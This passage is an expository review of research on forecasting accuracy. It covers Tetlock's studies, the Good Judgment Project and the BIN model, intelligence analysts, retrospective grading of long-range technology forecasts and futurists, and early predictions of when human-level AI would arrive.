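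Hedgehogs were also more likely to say 0% or 100%, so Tetlock tested whether they deserved extra credit when such forecasts came true. Suppose a forecaster says 100% whenever the true chance is 80%. Their expected Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.16 for someone who says 80%. Subtracting 0.05 from their score each time they are right would close the gap. With any larger bonus, someone who believed the chance was 80% would score better by saying 100%, and the score would no longer be proper. Tetlock found that no reasonable bonus made up for the hedgehogs' misses.

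Giving partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses to excuse. If a forecaster gave a 90% chance to a coup that failed, his error score would be 0.81. An auditor who agreed that the coup had nearly succeeded might count the outcome as 0.3 instead of 0, which would reduce the error score to 0.36. But only implausibly generous credit brought hedgehogs level with foxes. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups. Hedgehogs and foxes disputed outcomes about equally often, so allowing for those disputes did not help hedgehogs catch up either.

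### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project let Tetlock and his colleagues test ways of improving forecasts. It was one of five university-based teams in the tournaments of 2011 to 2015. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers needed a degree, and most were American men. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012, and could update their answers until each question closed. The 199 questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

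The project paid volunteers $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, and showed the best scores on leader boards. Volunteers therefore earned no money for predicting any particular outcome, though they could gain status by coming first.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to different combinations of training and group work. Some had no training, and others spent about 45 minutes learning either to build scenarios or to reason about probability. The scenario course included a warning against overpredicting change, while the probability course taught people to start from the frequency of similar events and to average several estimates. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but saw others' predictions, and some discussed their reasons online in teams.

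Both courses improved accuracy, the probability course more than the other. Forecasters also did better when they could see other people's forecasts, and better still when they worked in a team. In the second year the researchers kept only the probability course and put the top 60 performers from the first year in separate teams. The table gives average scores for the second year, on Brier's original scale, for questions open for at least a month.

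| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Untrained, in teams | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork improved the scores of untrained people by about 18%. The superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last. Their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year success had been only luck. But the researchers chose the superforecasters for their records and then put them in teams together, so the table can't show how much of their advantage came from skill and how much from good teammates.

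Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report on all four years of the training experiment in *Developing expert political judgment*. A course lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Their example of an error the course might prevent is the American claim in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries, and about 17% of Middle Eastern countries, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Analysts gave no sign of having considered these figures. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a sensible estimate would have been higher than 17%, but the base rate would have given analysts a reason to question a near-certain estimate.

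*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the volunteers and found that their accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time. Volunteers who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast more accurately, which fits Tetlock's earlier findings about foxes.

### Separating bias, information and noise

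A trained forecaster's Brier score may improve because the forecaster has a smaller bias, knows more or makes fewer random errors. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so Satopää and colleagues developed the BIN model (for bias, information and noise) to separate them.

The model imagines adding up all the evidence that bears on an event, including evidence that nobody has yet. Call the total *Z**, scaled to have a variance of 1. The event happens if *Z** is above zero. The forecaster has her own imperfect version of this total, *Z*. Then

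bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z**;

information = covariance of *Z* and *Z**;

noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z**.

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. If a forecaster has only good information, every movement in her *Z* reflects a real movement in *Z**, so the variance equals the covariance and the noise is zero. Information runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that she knows everything relevant. Her forecast is

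*p* = Φ(*Z*/√(1 − information)),

where Φ converts a value on the normal curve into a probability.

The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew that her forecasts were 15 points too high would lower them by that amount, so her answers would no longer show the bias. The model also assigns everyone in a group the same values for bias, information and noise. Satopää and colleagues began by treating all combinations of these values as equally plausible, then computed which ones best fitted the forecasts and outcomes.

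The study used yes/no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and concentrated on forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. "Yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and about 19% of the changes happened. Every ordinary group overestimated the chance of change, while the superforecasters had no clear bias in either direction.

The estimates are on the scale of *Z*, but it is possible to convert them into percentages. Under the model, the average forecast is

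Φ((mean of *Z** + bias)/√(1 + noise)).

For untrained people working alone, the mean of *Z** was −0.89, the bias was 0.46 and the noise was 0.91. These values imply an average forecast of about 38% for changes that happened 19% of the time. Without the noise, the same bias would have given an average of about 33%. For superforecasters, the formula gives an average forecast of about 21%, compared with the 20% of changes that happened on their questions.

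Bias and noise together made untrained individuals less accurate than a constant forecast of 19%, the frequency with which the events occurred. Their average Brier score was 0.21 on the modern scale. The constant forecast would have scored about 0.15, although nobody could have known the exact frequency in advance.

Each component's contribution to an improvement is hard to calculate because the components interact. Reducing bias, for example, may improve the score by a different amount when noise is high than when it is low, so the calculated contributions depend on the order in which the components are changed. Satopää and colleagues calculated the contributions for all six possible orders and averaged them, which gives the Shapley value. The table shows these averages converted into shares of the total improvement.

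| Comparison | Improvement in Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who worked alone | 7% | 11% | 0% | 89% |
| Training people in teams | 12% | 7% | 11% | 82% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 14% | 26% | 14% | 59% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 18% | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 33% | 30% | 19% | 51% |

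Training was meant to correct biases, but nearly all of its benefit came from reducing noise. Teamwork was the only experimental treatment that clearly reduced bias. Satopää and colleagues note that the researchers had told teams to question one another's views and avoid groupthink. They also suggest that noise is easier to reduce than bias because forecasters can reduce noise by avoiding extreme probabilities, whereas correcting a bias may require finding out how often similar events happen.

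For untrained individuals, removing all noise would have improved the Brier score by about 50%, removing all bias by 33% and supplying perfect information by 16%. These figures apply to individual forecasters, but shared bias makes up more of the remaining error in the average of a large survey. Satopää and colleagues later studied ways to combine forecasts and found that prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias.

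The superforecasters became slightly biased toward the status quo in about the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect competition caused this. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and gain a tiny advantage 19 times out of 20. She takes a large penalty if the event happens, but may accept that risk for a chance of coming first.

The BIN model would not detect every kind of directional bias. If half the people in a group overestimate the chance of change and half underestimate it by the same amount, the estimated bias is zero and their leanings are measured as noise. The same happens if each person overestimates the chance of changes she wants and underestimates the chance of those she dislikes, so some of the measured noise could be wishful thinking.

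### Intelligence analysts and national security officials

Tetlock's experts were overconfident, but a group of intelligence analysts working for the Canadian government were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and chose from nine probabilities between 0 and 100%. For example, they gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

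The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which the usual split divides as

0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (uncertainty) = 0.074.

Discrimination accounted for 76% of the uncertainty, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. Most of the miscalibration came from underconfidence, which was greater on harder and more important questions. A simple correction moved forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, for example from 75% to 90% and from 25% to 10%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But it also changed 90% to 100%, and a single miss at 100% makes the logarithmic score infinite.

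The average forecast was within about one percentage point of the share of events that happened. Directional bias could still have been present, because "yes" did not have a consistent meaning. One forecast might give the probability that a president would win an election and another the probability that he would not, so a consistent lean toward the president could have cancelled out in the average.

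Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their wording was too vague to judge whether they had come true. Of the forecasts in the reports, 16% had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Counting the vague forecasts as partial successes or failures raised the average score to 0.090, and treating the missing numbers as 50% raised it to 0.097. These are still good scores, though both calculations depend on values the researchers chose.

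The analysts may have been cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Managers and colleagues also helped revise the forecasts, so the results reflect the organisation more than individual analysts. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that examined 3,622 forecasts, found no support for another possible explanation, that the questions were easy because most countries do not start a war in any given six months. Forecasts expressed in words were again well calibrated and underconfident once the researchers translated them into numbers, and the reports' most authoritative judgements showed as much skill as the rest.

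Other people in national security did much worse. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials studying at defence colleges in the United States, Canada and Europe. The officials came from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

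This figure alone doesn't show whether the officials leaned toward "true" or were overconfident in both directions. Their errors would be symmetrical if 40% of the statements they gave a 10% chance were true, and all on one side if only 10% were. Friedman found that the officials were especially prone to false positives, which suggests that they did lean toward "true" as well as being overconfident. This could be because they expected too much to happen, or because people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

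The two studies don't contradict each other. The analysts wrote about regions they knew well and had colleagues to check their work, while the officials answered a researcher's survey. Some of the survey's questions were about the present, so the officials were not always forecasting. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance, which suggests that their overconfidence was partly a habit they could correct. They had made these errors despite having strong professional reasons to judge uncertainty well.

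### Short horizons and missing preferences

Most of these forecasts were about events only months away. The BIN analysis excluded questions open for more than 180 days, and the Canadian forecasts mostly concerned the following year. Tetlock's first study included forecasts up to five years ahead, and in *Long range subjective probability* he later studied forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. A 2022 tournament on existential risks asked about events as late as 2100, but nobody can score most of those forecasts yet. Within the Good Judgment Project, teamwork reduced bias more 60 days before a question closed than near the end. This may mean that forecasters are more biased when they have less information, but a difference over two months is weak evidence about bias in a forecast for 2040.

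In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock proposes keeping forecasting records for schools of thought as well as for individuals. He argues that a failed forecast is weak evidence against a theory of international relations, because the theory describes what happens when other things are equal, and they never are. A theorist's record can still show how far to trust her predictions about a policy's effects. If a realist, who explains events by the balance of power between states, repeatedly overestimates the chance of war, governments should discount her next warning even if they accept realism.

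A forecaster's school of thought shows which answer she has publicly defended, but she may not want that outcome. A realist, for example, may expect a war and dread it. The tournaments seldom recorded which outcomes forecasters wanted, although the organizers could easily have asked before each question. People who overestimate the chance of both welcome and unwelcome changes are biased toward predicting change, while those who overestimate only the chance of welcome changes may be engaging in wishful thinking. The published tournament results do not separate these two groups.

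## Long-range forecasts checked after the fact

People who forecast thirty years ahead seldom arrange for anyone to check the result. A researcher has to find the forecast decades later, decide what its wording meant and judge whether the event happened. Each of these choices can raise or lower the measured accuracy, so two studies of similar forecasts can produce very different figures. Many studies also record only whether a forecast was right, not whether the wrong ones were too early or too late.

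### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Long-range forecasts with stated probabilities are rare. Tetlock collected some as a sideline to his study of political experts, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He asked for the chance of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of these periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

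Both groups judged whether each of 21 countries or other actors would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, but left out countries such as Iceland that were very unlikely to build a bomb. They counted anyone who had studied or written about the subject professionally as a specialist. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

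The table gives average Brier scores. The baseline is the score for answering every question with the share of such events that happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | Share that happened | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
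| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists did better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test a bomb, while non-specialists gave 52%. Specialists also gave lower chances to the countries that did not, 9% compared with 13%. They had no advantage on borders.

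The scores worsen with the horizon, partly because more events happen in 25 years than in five. Someone who knew only how many borders would change, not which ones, would score 0.17 over 25 years and 0.09 over five. The specialists' error on borders was about a third below this baseline at five and ten years, but only about an eighth below it at 25. On nuclear weapons, their error at 25 years was still half the corresponding baseline. These ratios are rough because the scores are rounded, but they suggest that at 25 years the forecasters had lost most of their skill on borders and kept much of it on nuclear weapons.

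Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on engineering, which people understand better than the causes of secession. A sceptic could reply that the nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Scoring forecasts about them at several horizons, and for two groups of forecasters, doesn't give many independent events. Specialists in the 1990s may have worried about the right three countries partly by luck.

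Nuclear specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of one percentage point and non-specialists by three, although the researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their own field important. Both groups underestimated changes to borders, specialists by three points and non-specialists by two. Experts in Tetlock's larger study of shorter horizons had given too much probability to change, but the border forecasts show that this tendency doesn't extend to every subject.

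The answer scale may explain part of the error on borders. It offered only multiples of 10%, and participants were told to write zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. If the people who wrote zero believed on average that the chance was 2%, rounding down lowered the average forecast by 1.3 percentage points. That would be more than half of the shortfall on borders. It would also mean people overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by more than their answers show.

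A bias can also change direction with the forecast horizon. If a risk is constant, a 20% chance over five years implies a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later figures by less than a constant risk implies. Someone who starts too high and adds too little can overestimate the chance of an event in the near future and underestimate it over the long run. At some horizon the two errors can cancel, and the forecast will look well judged.

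People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.55 for the next ten years and 0.77 for the next hundred. Their theories may have mattered more at the longer horizon because there was less evidence to limit them. No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so people who gave low chances scored better. But this was a single outcome, and a war would have reversed the ranking.

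### What counted as a correct technology forecast

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" by the end of the century, from widespread business use of computers to human hibernation. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking), with 3 meaning "not yet".

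Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The rating scale combines whether something happened with how impressive the prediction was. A forecast rated 1 by four judges and 3 by the other four would pass, even though half of them thought it hadn't come true. If six judges gave it 2 and two gave it 3, it would fail, even though three-quarters thought it had.

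About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were accurate, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright asks whether the steady improvement of computer chips made this field easier to predict. The wording may also have helped, because two of the four best-rated forecasts, "pervasive business use of computers" and multiple applications for lasers, could come true in many ways.

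Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more than 45 successes. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They listed less likely innovations separately, with odds between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they gave each item on the main list a probability above 83%. If they had given each item 85%, their Brier score with 45 successes would be 0.41, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time.

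They overestimated how much of the new technology would arrive by about 40 points. But every item on the list was a prediction that something would arrive, so the list cannot show whether they leaned toward new technology or were overconfident in both directions. They also wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, although Muehlhauser thinks they meant this about their broad scenarios and not the list.

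Forecasts of military technology appear to have done much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments, scoring each forecast from 0 (not true) to 1 (entirely true). The average score was 0.76.

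Several of Kott and Perconti's choices affected this figure. They counted a technology as available if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. They left out statements too vague to assess and removed caveats, so "X may be possible if research on Y succeeds" became "X will be available". When judges disagreed, the researchers chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the subject best. The study appeared two years before most of the forecasts came due. Removing caveats makes a forecast harder to satisfy, but the other rules probably raised the score.

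Kott and Perconti defend their low bar for availability. Armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon, so requiring widespread use would test how well a forecast predicted politics as well as technology. Their low bar is reasonable for a research manager who wants to know what will be possible, but an investor who needs to know what people will buy would have to use a stricter test.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Among about 300 technology forecasts, 38 to 39% of those with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons.

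The difference between 14% and 0.76 comes partly from the scoring rules. If someone had predicted in 1995 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the first ones appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because the robots would have had to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

In a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) found no decline in accuracy at longer horizons. He extracted 769 forecasts looking at least ten years ahead from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population and the economy as well as technology. Mullins could establish the outcome of 435 of them, and 35% met the 30% rule. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. The longer forecasts came from different documents and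 often concerned different subjects, so this doesn't show that a given forecaster can forecast 25 years ahead as accurately as ten.

The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 16%. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report's questions may have been harder or badly worded.

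Mullins also concluded that every method was more accurate than a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The statistical tests don't support this for expert opinion. The starting assumption was that each method was at least as good as guessing, so the tests could only provide evidence that a method was worse. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time in the data used for the test, which was not low enough to reject that assumption but is no reason to think they were better than guesses.

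### Whether predicted dates were too early or too late

Fye and colleagues found that predicted dates were too late about as often as they were too early. Mullins reached the same conclusion. If this is right, technology forecasters as a group make large errors but have no directional bias about timing.

Mullins could calculate an error in years only for events that had happened, which left 236 of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis. On average, these events came about one year earlier than predicted. The other 187 forecasts had no arrival date, and any whose date had passed without the predicted technology arriving were too early. If half of the 236 events and all 187 of the others were late, the predicted dates were too early in 72% of cases. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 187 concerned economic growth or other quantities that cannot arrive late in the same sense.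 Fye and colleagues' study may have the same weakness, because Mullins adopted methods from that project.

Of the 58 expert forecasts in the main analysis, 39 had no arrival date, presumably in most cases because the event had not happened. The events in the other 19 happened on average 6.3 years earlier than predicted, so looking only at those would make the experts seem too pessimistic.

Some of the early arrivals were also artefacts of the scoring. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, criticised Mullins for treating every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the set of deep-space antennas that would be operating in 1985. The description was correct, but the antennas were already in place in 1972, so Mullins recorded an error of 13 years. Muehlhauser's other example is a forecast that fusion power would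 not be a significant source of energy in 2000. It does not predict an arrival, so it cannot be used to judge whether forecasters' dates were too early or too late.

The dates predicted for cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, were clearly too early. In 2021, Neil Dullaghan of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined 273 predictions, most of them by companies in the industry. Of the 84 whose dates had passed, 75 were wrong. Companies seeking investors may not have believed the dates they gave.

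But checking only the predictions that have come due favours finding ones that were too early. Suppose 100 engineers predict when commercial fusion will arrive, with their dates spread evenly between 2030 and 2080, and it arrives in 2055. The group has no bias, but an auditor in 2045 would find that about 30 of the dates had passed and that all of them were too early. Predictions that were too late could not be identified until fusion arrived. The 75 failed cultured-meat predictions also depended on overcoming the same technical and commercial obstacles, so they are not independent.

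### Experts' hopes for their own fields

Researchers can detect directional bias before the outcome is known if they also ask experts what they want to happen. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht did this in 2011 with data from six Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Participants gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The difference shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

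This is some of the most direct evidence of a link between preferences and numerical probabilities in long-range forecasting. It does not show that the preferences caused the forecasts, because the study did not assign preferences at random. Ecken and colleagues also compared the forecasts with preferences, not with what later happened. They proposed correcting probabilities for the bias, but if some desirable developments are more likely, the correction would remove useful information along with any wishful thinking.

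Tichy (2004) examined a Delphi survey on technology in Austria and found that people who rated themselves as top experts were more optimistic than those who knew the field less well. He attributed this to the experts' involvement in their subject and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an invention into a product that people adopt. Comparing the groups cannot show which one was right, because the top experts may have known about real advances that the others had missed.

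Tetlock's specialists had spent their careers on nuclear proliferation, yet they overestimated it less than other people did. This is a reason to be cautious about any general rule. Fearing an outcome is different from hoping for one, but both can make a forecaster's subject seem more important.

Energy researchers have often been too pessimistic about the technologies they study. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts of energy costs from experts and from statistical models with actual costs in 2019. Both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, though the models were generally closer. Many of the experts presumably wanted cheaper clean energy, so wishful thinking alone would have made their forecasts too optimistic. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and markets changed the industry in ways not evident from earlier experience.

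The same policies and growing markets helped lower the costs of several of these technologies, so they are not independent tests. Later forecasters were not always too pessimistic about energy, and those in a 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. An auditor who assumed that experts are optimistic about their own field would have adjusted the already pessimistic solar forecasts in the wrong direction.

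### Grading famous futurists

A futurist's accuracy score can depend heavily on the judge. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. He later reviewed 147 of them and judged 127, or 86%, to be entirely or essentially correct. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions, and they rated a little under half as true or weakly true. In a later exercise, volunteers gave that rating to only about a quarter of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. A stricter grader who looked at his record more broadly put his accuracy at 7%.

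Kurzweil had an interest in a high score, but disinterested judges can also disagree. One of his predictions for 2009 was that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. A lenient judge might give some credit because working speech recognition was on sale, while a strict judge would mark the prediction false because it said "most" text and nearly everyone still typed.

The way a judge divides a paragraph into predictions also affects the result. Suppose a futurist writes that computers will be small, cheap and able to hold a conversation, and only the last part fails. The sentence is wrong if the judge counts it as one prediction, but 67% correct if he counts it as three. A futurist who adds several safe claims to each bold one can therefore get a high score even if every claim that would have surprised his readers is wrong.

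In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research collected and graded predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. Their record was mixed. Close to half of Asimov's predictions were correct, and Heinlein did clearly worse. Holden Karnofsky, who had commissioned the work and was helping to run the foundation Open Philanthropy at the time, concluded that the record of such futurists was fine, considering how little effort they had put into forecasting.

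Critics replied that the graders had been too generous in crediting loosely worded predictions and counting easy ones. A recount would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the predictions meant. Newspapers had already praised Asimov's 1964 forecasts for 2014, but Kott and Perconti describe those assessments as anecdotal. People are also more likely to collect the predictions of a writer who is remembered for being right, so even a fair grading of Asimov is weak evidence about the average futurist of 1964.

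### How much these exercises can teach

Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts when making grants. He also chose the documents for Mullins's study, which the foundation funded. He concluded that he had learned little from past exercises, and that most of their problems came from how people had made the forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. RAND's 1964 report predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have met that description in very different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are clear but hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers checking it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged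 15 and over.

Most long-range forecasters also gave no probabilities, or used only words such as "possibly", so a study can find that they were often wrong but can't measure their calibration.

Researchers also seldom know how hard the questions were. Predicting in 1967 that businesses would use computers may have been bold or obvious, and nobody asked a group of ordinary readers at the time how likely it seemed. To address this, Mullins compared the forecasts with random guesses of any date up to 36 years ahead. Muehlhauser did not find this comparison convincing. Extending the existing trend would give a more useful baseline, since almost anyone who followed the news should be able to beat a random date.

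Weak incentives are another reason to doubt that the scores show what careful forecasters could achieve. Even the people who wrote the best-known studies seem never to have checked their forecasts afterwards, and may not have expected anyone else to. The studies are also poor guides to which methods work, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random, and a grant-maker's questions may differ from those in the record.

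Kott and Perconti are more optimistic. They argue that their results show long-term forecasting is accurate enough to guide research spending, and that partial credit deals with some of the vagueness in forecasts. If a predicted machine performs only one of two expected functions because nobody wants the other any more, they don't think the forecast should count as a complete failure. This is a fair point about usefulness, but partial credit gives judges more freedom, which a judge who wants a field to look predictable can use in its favour. A forecaster can reduce the problem by naming the judges in advance, as the forecasting site Metaculus did for a question about whether a claimed "low-energy nuclear reaction" would prove effective.

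The study by Tetlock and colleagues is open to fewer of the objections. Its forecasters gave probabilities, its questions were fairly precise, and the researchers compared the answers with simple baselines. A note added to Muehlhauser's review in 2023 cites it as further evidence. But the study had only 47 participants, who answered in a hurry, and the researchers call their probability scale flawed. It also had no questions about when a new civilian technology would arrive.

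Muehlhauser thinks that some people have exaggerated how quickly forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. Tetlock once wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but in the data from his first study, their discrimination fell only from 0.027 for forecasts of one or two years to 0.021 for those of mostly three to five years. Tetlock estimated that the experts' forecasts explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes at the shorter horizon and 13% at the longer one. Accuracy was therefore already low for forecasts of one or two years, and the longer horizon reduced it only slightly.

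An unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project supports the same conclusion. A little over a year before questions closed, ordinary forecasters could barely tell events that would happen from those that would not. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, although extrapolating from one year to ten or more is uncertain.

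## Early predictions of human-level AI and what was claimed about their bias

People have been predicting human-level AI, a machine that can match human thinking in general, since the first electronic computers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a computer would pass for a person about 30% of the time in a typed conversation. Some of the field's founders, who met at Dartmouth College in 1956, promised human-level AI within a few decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), argues that people often exaggerate this early hype, which came mainly from a few prominent researchers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. Only 18% chose 20 years or less for human-level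 AI, and 44% chose 50 years or more.

Two claims about predictions of human-level AI became popular, that people always predict it about 20 years away and that they expect it to arrive just before they would otherwise die. If either were true, the predicted date would depend more on the forecaster than on the technology.

### The database of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested both claims. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive.

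Few of the 95 predictions gave a year with a probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single date. He took the midpoint if someone gave a range, and the named year if someone gave it a 50% chance. For a survey, he used the median expert's answer. Some people had predicted AI slightly below human level or far above it, and he used their dates unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

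These choices affect the results. Under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, instead recorded the first year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also leaves out duplicates, survey results and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years. The median date of the remaining 65 predictions was 2030 under Armstrong's rules and 2037 under AI Impacts' rule.

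In the original database, 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and their horizons were much like those of the rest. In the blog post *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong (2012) argued that well-informed modern experts would be very unlikely to produce the same pattern as their mistaken predecessors. He thought it more likely that both groups had the same biases. Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the predictions on theoretical grounds, since experts tend to judge poorly without feedback and nobody predicting human-level AI had received any.

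But the database left out many of the people who doubted AI most. It contained no predictions from before the 1990s with a horizon longer than 50 years. Armstrong explained that earlier sceptics usually called AI impossible, which gave him no date to record, while later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two".

The data also covered too short a period to show that the horizon stayed constant. AI Impacts found only a weak correlation, 0.13, between the year of a prediction and its horizon, but most of the predictions were made within a 20-year span. If most people writing around 2010 expected AI in about 2030, their horizons would cluster near 20 years even if nobody habitually said "20 years". The six predictions from before 1980 all had horizons below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The earliest forecasters therefore seem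 to have been more optimistic than later ones.

### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. Under this law, people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive at the latest date they can expect to live to see. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had reportedly collected predictions of uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, and found that each person expected it when they would be about 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

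Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. They calculated the gap between the predicted date for AI and the predictor's expected death. If the law were true, most of the gaps would be close to zero, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero.

Even 22% could indicate a weak tendency if few predictions fell at other ages. Sotala had earlier posted the gaps between predicted AI and expected death for 37 people, assuming in most cases that they would live to 80. Six expected AI within five years of their expected death, and seven expected it between 6 and 16 years before. Predictions were therefore no more common around the time of death than in the decade or so before it.

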